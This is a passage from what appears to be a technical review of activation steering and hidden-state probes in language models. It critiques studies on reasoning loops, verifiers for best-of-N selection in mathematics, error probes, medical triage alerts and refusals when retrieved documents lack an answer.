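| Fitted weights, Astra's direction | 8 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Fitted weights, direction from Qwen's own outputs | 8 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

With the same direction, the fitted weights do about as well as Astra's edit, so Barry's gain is mostly in efficiency. The fitted weights change an eighth as many parameters, and each fit took about a minute, whereas Astra spent around eight hours on this part of the search.

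In the last two rows, Astra's artificial texts did about four points better than Qwen's real outputs on both mathematics tests. Real outputs add details of the particular problem to the direction. They may also mix in position and difficulty, because loops come late and productive reasoning comes early, and hard problems probably cause more loops than easy ones. Comparing looping and productive tokens from the same positions in real answers would show how much of the gap position explains. On IFEval the real outputs did slightly better, so the artificial texts' advantage may not extend far beyond mathematics.

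### Whether the loops needed a condition

Most of the jump from 7.9% to 48.1% comes from letting the model finish, rather than from improving its mathematical ability. Syed measured 41.0% accuracy for Qwen with its reasoning mode turned off. Astra also did not meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

Steering with a fixed strength can also stop the loops. Syed trained small sets of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers, choosing the weights with the largest gradients. Many of these weights multiply activations in the first three layers that hardly vary from token to token, so changing them adds nearly the same vector at every token, as fixed-strength steering does. To check this, Syed trained only the weights attached to four of these activations, then replaced the resulting edit with three fixed vectors. On 96 problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the vectors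 scored 45.8%, the edit 42.7% and the unedited model 11.5%.

Syed's broader edits, which may not work entirely in this way, behave quite differently from Astra's. On MATH-500 with the full 32,768 tokens:

| Edit | Correct | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Syed's, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Syed's, 139,750 weights at half strength | 46.7% | 16,230 |
| Astra's and Syed's 139,750 weights at half strength | 62.2% | 11,523 |

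Astra's edit lets the model think for a long time. The model gets 77% of the answers it finishes right, but it never finishes about a third of them. With Syed's smaller edit, the model finishes 88% of its answers, but only 52% of those are right. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model scored 39.5% with Syed's edit and 6.7% with Astra's.

The combination did best, but only after Syed weakened the constant push. With the push at full strength, the model almost always finished, but half of its answers were shorter than about 1,070 tokens and accuracy fell to 49.7%. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the constant push gets the model to stop once it is done.

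The two edits act on different layers and in nearly unrelated directions, so the comparison can't show how much Astra's varying strength contributes. It does show that the loops could be stopped without varying the strength. A constant edit is less risky here than for refusals, because nearly every answer from the unedited model loops, so few inputs need to be left alone.

### Choosing the layers for each input

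A system can also keep the strength fixed and vary the layers where it adds the vector. In the August 2026 study that opened this section, Nelwan and Wicaksono steered Llama 3 8B Instruct and Aya Expanse 8B toward six traits. For each training question, they ranked the 32 layers by how much adding each layer's vector on its own raised the probability of the matching answer. They then trained a small network to predict this ranking from the wording of the question. For a new question, the system steers at the three layers that the network ranks highest.

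The network reads a summary of the prompt from a separate embedding model, a model that turns text into a vector, so the condition here doesn't depend on the steered model's own hidden states. Average gains in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points on questions with room to improve, were:

| How the three layers were chosen | Llama 3 8B | Aya 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same layers for every question | 25.4 | 15.9 |
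| One of two sets, depending on the predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Predicted separately for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best of all 4,960 sets, using the correct label | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Averaged over the traits, predicting the layers separately recovers 93% of the best possible gain on Llama and 66% on Aya. A much simpler rule does as well or better. A classifier predicts whether "yes" or "no" matches the trait, and the system uses one fixed set of layers for "yes" and another for "no". Finding the two best sets took 155 times as many steered runs as training the network. With an equal budget, the simpler rule still did better on Aya but usually did worse on Llama.

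The exact choice of layers may matter little because many of them are interchangeable. The useful layers were mostly in the middle of the model, where vectors from different layers pointed in similar directions (the average cosine similarity was 0.65 on Llama and 0.61 on Aya). Whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no" matters more. The questions were balanced between the two, so a set of layers that generally pushes toward "yes" would help on one half and hurt on the other.

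Nelwan and Wicaksono's method also automatically adjusts how many layers to steer. It adds layers in ranked order, up to five, and stops when the gain levels off or the combined probability of "yes" and "no" drops substantially, a sign that steering is disrupting the answer. This kept nearly all of the gain with fewer layers.

The classifier was wrong in only 3.4% of tests, so the system could return the predicted matching answer and skip the steering. Steering would be useful if it also made the model express the trait in its own words, but the study measured only the choice between "yes" and "no" and the fluency of the explanations that followed.

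## Choosing and steering with the same signal in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to compare selection and steering because a program can check each solution's final answer. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used one probe for both in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The probe predicted which solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 0.95, but selecting solutions with it did clearly worse than majority vote, and steering along its direction changed accuracy by only a few points. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can be used to detect errors but not to change the reasoning that leads to them.

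The experiments don't support a conclusion that strong. Two selection methods from 2025, trained on many more solutions, had better results, and the steering test had several weaknesses.

### A reward for every token

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced a scoring method called SWIFT. At each token, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector h and computes a reward r and a gate g:

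r = w₁·h + b₁

g = σ(w₂·h + b₂)

The score of a solution is the average reward, weighted by the gates:

score = (g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + …) / (g₁ + g₂ + …)

Suppose a three-token solution has rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and −6, and gates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The plain average reward is −1.7, but the gate-weighted average is −4.7 because the last token has the largest gate. The reward and gate weights are trained using only whether each final answer was correct. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy averaged 57.5% with the gates and 54.8% without them.

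Guo and colleagues used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained SWIFT on eight sampled solutions to each of 6,000 problems. They compared it with reward models that read the text of a solution. The average percentages of MATH problems solved were:

| Samples per problem | SWIFT | Skywork, the best ready-made reward model | EurusRM, fine-tuned on the same solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
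| 1 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| 4 | 54.3 | 50.9 | 49.6 |
| 16 | 58.5 | 53.3 | 52.4 |
| 64 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 51.3 |

The lead was smaller on easier problems. On GSM8K, SWIFT averaged 89.0% and the fine-tuned EurusRM 88.4%.

For Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, while the text reward models have around 7 billion or more. SWIFT also scores solutions orders of magnitude faster, though generating the samples takes just as much compute. A version that uses only the model's logits averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as Skywork.

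Guo and colleagues also tried the pairwise loss that Yudin used for factual questions. It averaged 57.0%, slightly below the 57.5% for ordinary classification. Pairing may not have helped because, with eight solutions per problem, an ordinary classifier is already trained on both right and wrong solutions to many of the same problems.

The comparison doesn't include a selector based on surface features or majority voting, even though most of these problems have short answers that a program could count. In one example, the model had to choose from five options for the number of ways to arrange some coloured cones. It answered "5184", which was not an option, and SWIFT gave its most negative score to the marker that ends the answer. A simple format check would also have rejected this solution.

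### Combining a verifier with voting

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, did include majority vote. Their verifier, LiLaVe, uses a large set of small decision trees to score hidden states from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens, then averages the 80 scores. For each dataset, they trained it on about 5,000 solutions by Llama 3.1 8B.

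Across five sets of mathematics problems, LiLaVe averaged an AUROC of 0.86. Two text verifiers with 8 billion parameters, each trained on more than 250,000 examples, averaged 0.82 and 0.87. LiLaVe scored 1,319 finished solutions in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, about 350 times faster than a text verifier on a data-centre graphics processor. Including the time to generate the solutions, the speed-up is at most about twofold.

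Returning the highest-scoring solution worked worse than majority vote once there were many samples. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier overrates. A vote weighted by the verifier's scores did best on every dataset. For example, if three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.3 each, and one gives 15 and scores 0.8, choosing the highest-scoring solution returns 15, while the weighted vote returns 12 because its scores add up to 0.9. The weighted vote's gain over a plain vote was largest on MATH and only slight on variations of school problems.

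The verifier can also reduce the number of samples. The model writes one solution and returns it if the verifier's score is high enough. Otherwise, it draws more samples and takes a vote. For example, if 60% of first solutions pass and each remaining problem needs 16 more samples, the average is 7.4 samples per problem. For small and medium budgets, this method was more accurate than always voting with the same total number of samples.

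A probe can also save computation within a single solution. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then continue to check it or try alternatives. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether each intermediate answer was right and stopped the model once the probe's score was high enough. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. Yuan and colleagues cite this work as an example of best-of-N selection, but it uses the probe to decide when to stop a single solution, not to choose among several.

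Stopping at a fixed score requires good calibration. A probe trained on MATH still had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, a harder competition, but its scores differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points. The same threshold could therefore stop the model at many wrong answers.

In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues apply a probe to individual reasoning steps so that a system can choose among several versions of a step before continuing.

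### One error probe, two uses

Yuan and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of one greedy solution to each of 100 MATH problems. On 200 other problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.95 for Qwen2.5 3B but lower for some larger models, such as 0.74 for Qwen2.5 7B.

In one example, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question is how much milk they give in a week. The model correctly calculated 260 litres a day but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gave a 93% probability of error.

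For selection, Yuan and colleagues sampled up to 12 solutions and returned the one with the lowest predicted probability of error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and number of samples | Random pick | Probe | Majority vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, 3 samples | 59 | 58 | 63 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 8 samples | 60 | 63 | 67 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 12 samples | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
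| Qwen2.5 7B, 3 samples | 71 | 71 | 71 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8 samples | 70 | 73 | 76 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 12 samples | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

A correct solution was usually available, so the main problem was ranking. By contrast, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that a lack of correct answers to choose from limited selection on competition mathematics.

For steering, they scaled the probe's weights to length 1 to get a direction ŵ, and changed the hidden state during generation:

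h' = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

The product h·ŵ is the component of the hidden state along the error direction. Steering multiplies this component by 1 − α and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. A strength of 1 removes it, and larger values reverse it:

| Strength α | Component multiplied by | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 55% | 61% |
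| 2 | −1 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | −4 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | −7 | 47% | 64% |

At its best strength, steering gained 3 points on the 3B model and 4 on the 7B model. Selecting among 12 samples gained 2 points over greedy decoding on the 3B model and none on the 7B model, so steering did slightly better while generating about a twelfth as much text. But the best of five steering strengths was chosen after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in favour of steering. The 3B model's accuracy with greedy decoding was also 53% in one experiment and 60% in the other, so the two seem to have used different problems.

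### Why selection failed despite the high AUROC

The AUROC of 0.95 was calculated across solutions to different problems, so it may partly reflect problem difficulty. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by sampling five solutions to each of 50 problems. For the 3B model, 18 problems had both correct and wrong solutions. On those problems, the average predicted probability of error was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for correct ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, this would correspond to a within-question AUROC of about 0.65, the same as Xi and colleagues found for Qwen3-14B on factual questions. For Qwen2.5 14B, the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.54.

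Training on only one solution per problem probably contributed. The probe also had to fit 2,048 weights from 100 examples, whereas SWIFT learned from 48,000 solutions. Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.956 with only 20 training problems, but this AUROC again measures ranking across problems, so it doesn't show that 20 are enough for selection.

Piotrowski and colleagues tested verifiers on GSM8K solutions sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Verifiers trained on one greedy solution per problem had an average AUROC of 0.785, compared with 0.827 for those trained on eight solutions sampled at 0.8. These are also overall AUROCs, so the effect on selection could be larger or smaller. Choosing a different layer would probably not have helped much, because when Xi and colleagues tried all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, selection accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 77.8%.

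The results are also noisy. A random pick should have the same average accuracy at any number of samples, but for the 3B model it varied between 56% and 60%. The probe's 6-point lead over a random pick at 12 samples is therefore uncertain, though it also fell 13 points behind majority vote, which is harder to explain by chance.

Some of the highest AUROCs may also reflect unfinished solutions. Qwen2.5 72B solved only 33% of the training problems, fewer than the 3B model, and its probe had the highest AUROC, 0.98. Yuan and colleagues list a 512-token limit for solutions. If that limit cut off many of the larger model's solutions, a probe on the last token could identify them without detecting any mathematical error. They found no significant difference in length between right and wrong text for the 3B model, but report no such check for the 72B model.

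*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much such a limit can matter. Its author, Jan Kirin, counted 61% of a model's GSM8K answers as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that a program could read were correct.

### Problems with the steering test

Reversing a hidden state's component along ŵ can push the state away from correctness. Suppose correct solutions average −1 along ŵ and wrong ones average 1. Setting α = 2 swaps these averages, so steering pushes the solutions that were going well toward error.

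Removing the component causes another problem when its averages for correct and wrong solutions are both far from 0. For example, if correct solutions average 10 and wrong ones 12, removal sets both to 0. Subtracting 2 from every hidden state's component would instead move the average for wrong solutions to 10. Yuan and colleagues did not test a constant shift like this.

The steering may also not match the probe. The probe was fitted to hidden states in which each number had been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the paper's sample code applies the probe's weights to the original numbers. If the experiments did the same, a strength of 1 didn't remove exactly what the probe measured.

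The test also lacks useful comparisons with a random direction and a difference of means. When Li and colleagues steered toward truthful answers, the difference of means gained about three times as much as probe weights. Yuan and colleagues report only accuracy, not the numbers of corrected and disrupted solutions. On 200 problems, a 4-point gain means 8 more correct solutions. That could come from 8 corrections and no disruptions, which would be good evidence of an effect, or from 28 corrections and 20 disruptions, which could easily be chance.

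Kirin's experiments are stronger evidence that a readable signal can be hard to use for control. They used a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including probe weights, the difference of means and vectors trained to increase success. Steering changed the outputs, but none of the seven methods consistently improved accuracy. One trained vector raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. These tests were also small, and Kirin limits the conclusion to the methods and steering strengths tried.

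A single direction may also be poorly suited to correcting many mathematical errors. To correct the milk calculation, the model has to replace 30 with 7, while another problem may need a different sign or a missing case. A vector that represents "error" in general doesn't contain any of these corrections. It could still help if many failures had the same cause, as with the model that kept repeating itself until it ran out of tokens.

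### Revising solutions and replacing hidden states

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to review their solutions and correct any errors. Doing this for every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points on both models. Even when an oracle limited the revisions to wrong solutions, accuracy rose by only 1 point. On the 3B model, revision therefore fixed about 1 in 40 wrong solutions. If it fixed the same number when applied to every problem, it must have spoiled about 4 in 60 correct ones. A perfect probe couldn't have gained more than the oracle did, so this experiment is a weak test of the probe.

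Piotrowski and colleagues had more success with revision. Their prompt told Llama 3.1 8B that its solution was wrong, whether or not it was. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 15–30 points. Revising only those with low LiLaVe scores raised accuracy substantially on linear equations and on a harder version of the school problems, and slightly on the other two sets. These gains use the best score threshold for each dataset, which a developer would have to find on separate problems.

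Yuan and colleagues describe activation patching as their strongest test of causation. They took hidden states from a correct solution and inserted them while the model was generating a new solution to the same problem, either replacing its hidden states or mixing the two. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Change to the hidden states | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 33 |
| Replaced with those of a correct solution | 35 | 33 |
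| 30% from the correct solution | 52 | 20 |
| 50% from the correct solution | 0 | 7 |
| Error component reduced (α = 0.5) | 65 | 47 |
| Error component reversed (α = 2) | 61 | 47 |

An equal mixture did more damage than complete replacement, which suggests that the mixing itself disrupted the model. Two solutions to the same problem usually have different words at the same position, so a mixture might combine the hidden state for an equals sign with that for a digit. By contrast, when Cheng and colleagues swapped "Germany" for "France", the two hidden states had matching roles in the sentence. Mixing two correct solutions would be a useful control, because if that also destroyed the output, the damage would be unrelated to correctness.

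In the last two rows, accuracy on the 7B model rose from 33% to 47%, which contradicts the claim that every intervention failed. But all the 7B figures match a whole number of correct answers out of 15, so the rise may come from only two more correct answers.

Of the four methods, only steering and patching changed hidden states. Selection and revision test whether the probe can find errors and whether the model can fix them, so their failure isn't evidence about causation, and success in selection wouldn't prove causation either. "Not shown to be causal" would be a fairer summary of Yuan and colleagues' results than "not causal".

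### What the text already reveals

Yuan and colleagues also argue that models conceal their errors. For the 3B model, a probe on the hidden state after the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier based on the words in that step had 0.59. However, the hidden state also reflects the problem itself, which the classifier wasn't given. Word counts are also a poor way to check mathematics, since they barely differ between 260 × 7 and 260 × 30.

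Better models can recover much more from the text. Piotrowski and colleagues had Phi-3.5-mini write solutions, then gave the finished text to Llama 3.1 8B and scored Llama's hidden states. On 500 MATH problems, the AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.93 using Phi's own hidden states. Most of the signal is therefore available to another model that only reads the solution.

Kirin found something similar on synthetic logic questions. A probe on the looped model's first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, had an AUROC of 0.758. A fine-tuned language model that read the same text reached 0.770. On a new set of 1,164 questions, combining simple facts about the question with the token probabilities gave 0.681, about as good as the 0.683 from the hidden states.

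The probe carried some information beyond difficulty. In pairs of answers to the same question, it ranked the correct one higher 74% of the time. But a simple text classifier was right 75% of the time, and the probe's accuracy above chance came almost entirely from pairs in which the wrong answer came earlier. The probe may have been detecting that an answer was rushed rather than that its logic was mistaken.

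Surface features also explain much of Kirin's selection result, in which the probe did no better than a selector based on length and formatting. For 34 of the 39 questions, at least one of the four responses had no readable final answer, and for 26, avoiding such responses guaranteed a correct pick.

Kirin then sampled new answers until each question had four with readable final answers. On 32 questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a correct one 27 times and the surface selector 24 times. Random choice would average 20.7. Hidden states may have helped here, but the 95% interval for the probe's advantage over the surface selector runs from −6 to 25 percentage points.

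### Detecting corrupted reasoning without predicting failure

Even a probe that almost always detects an error may not show whether the error will affect the final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five model configurations multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. The wrong results included values that were off by one or ten times too large. A linear probe distinguished corrupted from correct contexts with an AUROC above 0.98, and its AUROC was at least 0.91 on kinds of errors it had not seen in training.

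Among the corrupted problems, however, its AUROC for predicting failure was only 0.47–0.53. Goel and colleagues counted a failure when a model got a problem wrong with the corrupted value but right without it.

The two results are compatible, because the probe learned to detect a wrong value and every corrupted problem contains one. If all the corrupted problems score close to 1, the small differences between their scores may not predict which errors the model will go on to correct. The result does not rule out predicting failure from hidden states, which would require a probe trained on failures. The models also solved only 23–31% of the uncorrupted problems, so there were few correct answers that corruption could turn into wrong ones.

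Goel and colleagues tried three ways of responding to the probe's warnings. Telling the model to recheck its work gave no clear benefit. Regenerating the suspicious value cut the share of corrupted problems that triggered a warning from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy hardly improved, and regeneration made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

Selection worked best. When the probe raised a warning, the model wrote several versions of the next step, and the system kept the one with the lowest error score. On Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. On Qwen2.5 3B, it made one correct answer wrong, but it corrected more answers than it made wrong on all three models with complete results. Selection took about ten times as much computation.

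## Correcting missed emergencies in medical triage

Basu and colleagues tested whether steering could correct models that missed patients needing urgent help in medical triage. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, who studied mathematics, they counted corrected and spoiled answers separately. A probe separated hazardous from benign cases almost perfectly, but most steering attempts corrected no more answers than they spoiled. The best one raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 out of 144.

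The paper's experiments are too weak to support its conclusion that inference-time steering may have fundamental limitations, mainly because the grading was crude and the autoencoder was poorly trained. They do raise the more practical question of why anyone would steer the model when the probe could flag emergencies directly.

### What the probe could read

A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, including 132 hazards. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of those were hazards. Three physicians labelled every case.

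In its written answers, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and 40 of the 256 benign cases (16%). A linear probe on layer 23 had an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract 45% from 98% and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above benign cases, not the share of hazards it catches at a particular threshold. The gap in accuracy, which is easier to compare, is 26 points (96% for the probe and 70% for the written answers).

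The mix of sources may also have raised the probe's score. Physicians wrote most of the hazard cases, while most benign cases were real messages, so a probe that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 0.83. The actual probe scored higher, but it reached 0.964 even at the first layer, where the average hidden state reflects little more than which words the text contains. A classifier based on word counts would therefore have been a useful baseline.

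### Corrections and disruptions

Concept steering used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. Each concept has an activity between 0 and 1 that a user can overwrite. For each case, Basu and colleagues changed the activities of the 20 concepts most closely associated with the case's type of hazard.

The other three methods used Qwen. One changed the features of a sparse autoencoder, which the next part explains. The remaining two both add a difference of means, namely the average hidden state for hazards the model caught minus the average for hazards it missed, scaled to length 1. The paper calls this activation patching at layer 22 and a separator vector at layer 23. (Activation patching usually means replacing hidden states, as Yuan and colleagues did.)

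| Method and strength | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards disrupted | Net | Net of random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 | −3 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation patching, 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 | None reported |
| Activation patching, 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 | None reported |
| Separator vector, 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 | 0 |
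| Separator vector, 5 | Not given | Not given | +10 | −6 |
| Separator vector, 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 | Not run |

The concept result in the table comes from setting the hazard concepts to zero, which should have made the model less likely to flag hazards if those concepts affected its answers. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 answers and disrupted 29. The model then flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had caught, so its first answer hardly predicted its second. Steerling was also a poor subject for this test because it barely distinguished hazards from benign cases before steering, flagging 35% of the former and 30% of the latter.

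The separator vector gave the most encouraging result. At strength 1 it did no better than a random direction, which corrected seven answers and disrupted seven. At strength 5 the separator vector had a net gain of ten correct answers, while the random direction corrected three and disrupted nine. This gap makes a real effect likely, although the best result, at strength 10, has no random control because running one didn't fit into the four-hour computing budget. The net gain was still growing at the highest strength tested, so the study didn't find the limit of what this vector could correct.

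Some of the changes at strength 1 may be unrelated to steering. Basu and colleagues list a temperature of 1 for the baseline answers and greedy decoding for the steered ones. If the 65 and 79 come from the sampled answers, a few cases would have switched in each direction even without a steering vector.

The separator vector may work less well in practice, for two reasons. The researchers built it from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, and they report no steered results for the 256 benign cases, where a push toward "urgent" could easily cause false alarms. If steering wrongly flagged 24% of the 216 benign cases that Qwen had passed correctly, the same share as for missed hazards, it would add about 52 false alarms along with the 15 extra detections.

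### Why the autoencoder features changed nothing

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of feature vectors, only a few of which are active at a time. It first computes how active each feature is, then rebuilds the hidden state from those activities:

f = r(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

As before, r sets negative values to zero. Training makes the rebuilt state ĥ as close to h as possible while penalising the total activity of f, which pushes most of its entries to zero. Ideally, each remaining feature stands for something recognisable, such as chest pain. To steer the model, a researcher changes chosen entries of f and passes the resulting ĥ to the next layer.

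Basu and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on only 62,662 hidden states, fewer than four per feature. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, a project that trained autoencoders on the same Qwen model and one Llama model, used 500 million. Basu and colleagues' autoencoder was also less sparse than those that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released for newer Qwen models, with an average of 1,455 features active at each token compared with 50 or 100. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to their average level in the cases Qwen had caught, leaving well over a thousand other active features unchanged.

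No case changed from missed to caught, or from caught to missed, even with doubled values or random features. The paper suggests that later layers compensated for the change. However, replacing a hidden state with an imperfect copy should alter at least a few of the 144 answers, since 14 changed after even a short random vector was used. A programming error that left the hidden states untouched would also produce no changes in any condition. Comparing the logits with and without the intervention would show whether it took effect.

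Autoencoder steering has worked better in other studies. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* raised some features and lowered others in three models that write chest X-ray reports, and the reports improved. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labelled data to choose features and steered much more successfully than the autoencoders in *AXBENCH*, though not quite as well as prompting. The zeros in the triage study are therefore weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

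### Grading and the choice of position

A program graded the triage answers by searching for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". The prompt described a message shared by a care coordinator, so the model often wrote that someone should contact the patient's healthcare provider, which matched none of the phrases. Refining the list raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73% of hazards and reduced the number counted as missed from 79 to 39. Another 21 hazards concerned privacy, and a sensible answer to those may not mention a doctor.

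Basu and colleagues argue that the grading doesn't bias the effect of steering, because they graded steered and unsteered answers the same way. But the grading also determined which cases went into the separator vector. About half of the cases in the "missed" group were there because of their wording, so the vector may point partly toward phrases on the list. If steering changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor", the program would count a correction even though the advice was the same.

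A further problem is that the probe and the steering used different positions. The probe read the average hidden state over all input tokens, and the separator vector seems to come from the same averages, but the researchers added it only at the last token. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, compared two such positions on 60 triage cases. The table shows how well probes could identify emergencies, with ranges covering multiple-choice and free-text answers:

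| Model | AUROC, patient's description | AUROC, last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.49–0.53 |

In Qwen3-8B, the probe detected urgency perfectly from the description but not at all from the last token. If Qwen 2.5 behaves similarly, a vector averaged over the description may be a poor match for the last token's state. Building the vector from last-token states, or steering the description's tokens, would test this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' steering of the smaller Gemma model changed at most 2 of 60 answers, but it targeted the effect of the answer format rather than urgency.

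### Raising an alert directly

Triage ends in a yes-or-no decision, and the probe already provides one. A system could notify a nurse whenever the probe's probability exceeds a cut-off, regardless of what the model writes. Basu and colleagues suggest this as future work.

The cut-off should depend on the cost of each kind of error, as Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, explain. Suppose a missed emergency costs r times as much as a false alarm, and a case has probability p of being an emergency. An alert has an expected cost of 1 − p, and staying silent costs r × p. The alert is cheaper when:

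p > 1/(1 + r)

If a missed emergency is ten times as costly, the system should raise an alert at any probability above 1/11, or about 0.09.

This rule needs probabilities that are right for the messages the system will receive. In the triage study, 36% of all cases were hazards but only 6% of the real messages were. A probe calibrated on the full set would therefore overestimate the risk of real messages. To correct for this, multiply the odds p/(1 − p) by the ratio of the real odds to those in the full set:

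(12/188) / (144/256) ≈ 0.113

The correction changes a probability of 0.5 (odds of 1) to about 0.10 (odds of 0.113). The cut-off of 0.09 corresponds to 0.47 on the probe's original scale, close to the usual 0.5.

The layer 23 probe had an accuracy of 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 cases. Basu and colleagues don't report how many of those were missed hazards, so the table gives both extremes. It applies the study's error rates to 10,000 messages with 600 hazards, and counts ten points for each miss and one for each false alarm:

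| Method | Missed hazards | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's written answers | 329 | 1,469 | 4,759 |
| Separator vector at strength 10, if it adds no false alarms | 267 | 1,469 | 4,139 |
| Probe alert, if all 15 errors were misses | 63 | 0 | 630 |
| Probe alert, if all 15 were false alarms | 0 | 551 | 551 |

The alert has a far lower penalty than steering in either case. Better grading reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. If Qwen missed only 39 of 144 hazards, it would miss about 163 of the 600, for a penalty of 1,630 before counting false alarms.

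The calculation assumes that real hazards are as easy to detect as physician-written ones. The study can't show this because its data include only 12 real hazards, and the probe's 15 errors could include all of them. A hospital would have to test the alert on many more real emergencies before relying on it.

An alert also leaves the written answer unchanged, so a patient could read a reassuring reply while a nurse receives a warning. Steering could in principle correct the reply, but withholding it or replacing it with a prewritten instruction is simpler.

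People without access to hidden states can instead ask the model for the probability that a case is an emergency. Yamin and colleagues did this with several recent models on 576 cases from an earlier study. In that study, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies. The probabilities ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95–0.99. Most were badly calibrated, but a developer can partly offset this by using reviewed cases to choose the cut-off.

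The researchers also told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, in the prompt that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Such instructions had little effect on small models without reasoning.

Part of the gap between what the probe detects in Qwen and what Qwen answers may come from a badly placed threshold, as Villuri and colleagues found in logic problems. Basu and colleagues tried a safety-focused prompt only on Steerling, so we don't know whether a prompt sentence about the consequences of errors would have helped Qwen more than the separator vector did.

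### Refusing to answer from poor sources

Steering had some success on a related problem, in which a model answers questions from documents that a search system supplies. The model should decline to answer if the documents don't contain the answer, and point out the conflict if the documents disagree. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, built a test from 2,391 questions, each with three sets of five documents. One set supports a single answer, one lacks the answer and one supports two conflicting answers. The researchers replaced names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory.

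To steer the models, Huq and colleagues subtracted the mean hidden state for answerable questions from the means for questions without an answer and questions with a conflict. They added these vectors at one layer at a time, using a single strength of 1, and tested them on 40 examples of each of the latter two types. Steering partly controlled whether models refused or reported a conflict. It worked best in the middle-to-late layers, and usually when applied to the output of a layer's small network rather than the residual stream, although hidden states from the residual stream usually gave the best probes. Steering in the last layers reduced accuracy, especially in Granite 3.1 8B. The team left out two of their 16 models because these always gave an answer, with or without steering.

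None of the 80 examples had a supported answer, so the test can't detect needless refusals. A vector that made a model refuse everything would score 50%, even though the model would be useless. The triage study has the same problem with its benign cases. Huq and colleagues also don't report a comparison with a random direction.

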